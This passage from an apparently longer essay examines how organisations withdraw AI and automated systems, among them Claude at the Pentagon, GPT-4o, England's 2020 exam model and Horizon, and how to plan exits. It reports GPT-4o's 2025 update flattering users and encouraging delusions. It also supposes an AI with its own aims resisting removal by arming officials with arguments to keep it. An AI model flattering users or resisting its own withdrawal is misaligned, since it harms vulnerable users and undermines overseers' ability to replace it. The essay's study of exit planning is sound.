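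On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

The separation is also incomplete. The Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. A government may still want a company's next model soon after banning its products, if the model is good enough.

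### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI's first attempt to retire GPT-4o lasted about a day, even though no court or contract prevented the retirement. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had treated the older model as a friend or companion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to bring it back for paying customers.

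In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' delusions. Users posted examples, and OpenAI restored the previous version within four days. Some testers had felt beforehand that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good. By the end of 2025, several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

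OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because free users couldn't choose it, and 0.1 per cent of several hundred million people is several hundred thousand. But OpenAI had given its newer models warmer personalities, and most users had switched to them.

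The April update was easy to withdraw because OpenAI still had the earlier version and users hadn't had time to grow attached to the new one. By August, people had been using GPT-4o for over a year. Stopping a model before release is even easier, as with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-4o's users briefly opposed its withdrawal, much as truckers defended the freight industry, although the users' livelihoods didn't depend on the model. A regulator's staff are unlikely to become attached to the system that drafts their letters, so attachment probably matters more for products aimed at the public.

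### Exam grades reversed in four days

The quickest withdrawal, of a statistical model used to grade pupils in England, also returned decisions to people. In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict their pupils' grades, then adjusted many of the predictions with a model that drew on each school's past results. Nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades pupils received on 13 August were lower than their teachers had predicted.

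Pupils noticed at once and protested in the streets. Ministers first defended the model, but on 17 August the government dropped it and gave pupils their teachers' grades if those were higher. Scotland had abandoned a similar method the week before, which made the reversal easier to defend.

The government could act so fast because the teachers' grades were already on file and it did not have to recruit or train anyone. The pupils could also compare the two results, while the older homeowners whom the insurers overcharged had no second price to look at. But going back to the teachers' grades pushed the share of A-level entries with one of the two highest grades to well over a third, from about a quarter in 2019, and universities had to find room for many more students than they had planned.

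### What slowed each withdrawal

| System | Time to withdraw | Main obstacle | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | Five years after the first legal warning | Officials and ministers defending an earlier decision | Checks against evidence such as payslips |
| Horizon | Still running 25 years after early complaints | Denial of errors, then no working replacement | Nothing by 2025 |
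| Claude at the Pentagon | Seven months after the order | Security approvals and links to other software | Other companies' AI |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Six months after the first attempt | Attached, paying users | Newer OpenAI models |
| England's exam model | Four days after the results | Ministers' first refusal | Teachers' grades |

Officials protecting their earlier decisions caused the longest delays, even though the software involved was fairly simple. Admitting that Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was unreliable meant admitting that innocent people had gone to prison. An AI that had made thousands of decisions for a regulator would create the same problem, since each official who had approved its work would have something to lose from an investigation.

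Lost skill, which is central to the scenario's second claim, wasn't the main obstacle in any of the five cases. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the Pentagon had used Claude for less than two years and England's teachers never stopped judging their pupils. Horizon had been in use long enough for people to forget older methods, but nobody proposed going back to paper accounts, so the case doesn't show whether they could have done so.

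The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI, rather than going without, because it feared its rivals. Michael said that relying on a model that had fallen behind the leading ones would put soldiers at a disadvantage. Having no such models would presumably have seemed even worse.

None of the five systems acted to prevent its removal. Robodebt, Horizon and the exam model could not have done so. In the ruling, Lin treated it as undisputed that deployed copies of Claude don't change by themselves and that Anthropic can't alter them or shut them down. GPT-4o's defenders were people. These cases are therefore evidence about unplanned drift and the power of companies and officials. A system with aims of its own might make every obstacle in the table worse, for instance by giving nervous officials arguments for keeping it.

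### Replacing an AI and returning work to people

The Pentagon and OpenAI showed that an organisation can stop using a particular AI system, but not that it can manage without AI. During the move away from Claude, one US official told DefenseScoop that staff could no longer hand in work unless they had run it through AI at least once (Vincent). The official wanted to force people to learn the technology. A department can therefore become less dependent on one supplier while becoming more dependent on AI.

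Replacing the system with another supplier's may be enough to address capture by companies, because it ends the first supplier's influence. It would do almost nothing about unplanned drift, because the Retail Finance Office's supervisors would still lack practice. If the problem is capture by AI, the result would depend on whether the new system shared the old one's aims, which could happen if both developers used similar training methods.

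Some companies have returned work to people, usually soon after automating it. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The union objected that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank admitted its mistake and offered the staff their jobs back. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but a year later it began recruiting people again because quality had suffered. It kept the assistant for most enquiries.

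Both companies acted while experienced workers were easy to find. In the mathematical models of lost skill, a society that waited until nobody could do the work would need years of practice to regain the skill. No well-documented case tests this prediction with modern AI, because few organisations have used it for long enough.

### Preparing to leave

Organisations can make a system easier to withdraw by preparing in advance. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on only one model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier (Vincent). The Pentagon now aims to use several. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI agreed to supply its models, but the move still took months, so a contract with a second supplier is much less useful than a second system that already has its security approvals and connections. The Pentagon's new arrangement should make the next change quicker, though nobody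 has tested it.

Financial regulators already require banks to plan for losing an important technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to write and test exit strategies for critical services. Firms rarely carry out these plans outside tests, so there is little evidence that they work.

Some of the best evidence on whether staff can take over from automated systems comes from cyberattacks, because they force an organisation to stop using its computers without warning. In March 2019 an attack hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, and workers at many plants switched to manual controls and paper orders. Its extrusion business ran at about half its normal output in the first week and at 70 to 80 per cent soon afterwards. Employees who remembered how to work without the computers helped keep production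 going.

Ireland's public health service had a harder time after a cyberattack in May 2021. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. An independent review found that the service was badly prepared and hadn't rehearsed its technical response. Hospitals are more complicated than aluminium plants, so the comparison doesn't prove that preparation made the difference. In both cases, though, people could still do a good part of the work.

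Rehearsed shutdowns have a better record in computing. Netflix deliberately shuts down some of its own servers during working hours to make sure the service keeps running without them. When Amazon, its host, had to restart many machines in September 2014, 22 of Netflix's database servers failed to come back, but viewers noticed nothing because other servers took over automatically. A rehearsal to test whether people could take over from an automated system would have to leave the work to them.

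Before the Retail Finance Office delegated anything, it had one supervisor for every 16 firms. Without AI, its remaining 180 supervisors could cover 2,880 of the 8,000 firms at that ratio, or 36 per cent, if they still had the skill. A useful exit plan would list in advance the firms they would cover, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. It would also let the Office suspend the deadlines that only a machine can meet.

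The Office could then switch the system off for one week each quarter and see how much of the list its supervisors got through. It might also keep 20 of them working permanently without AI, so that they could train the rest. That would commit 11 per cent of its supervisors to guarding against an emergency that might never come, and their posts would be easy to cut when money was short.
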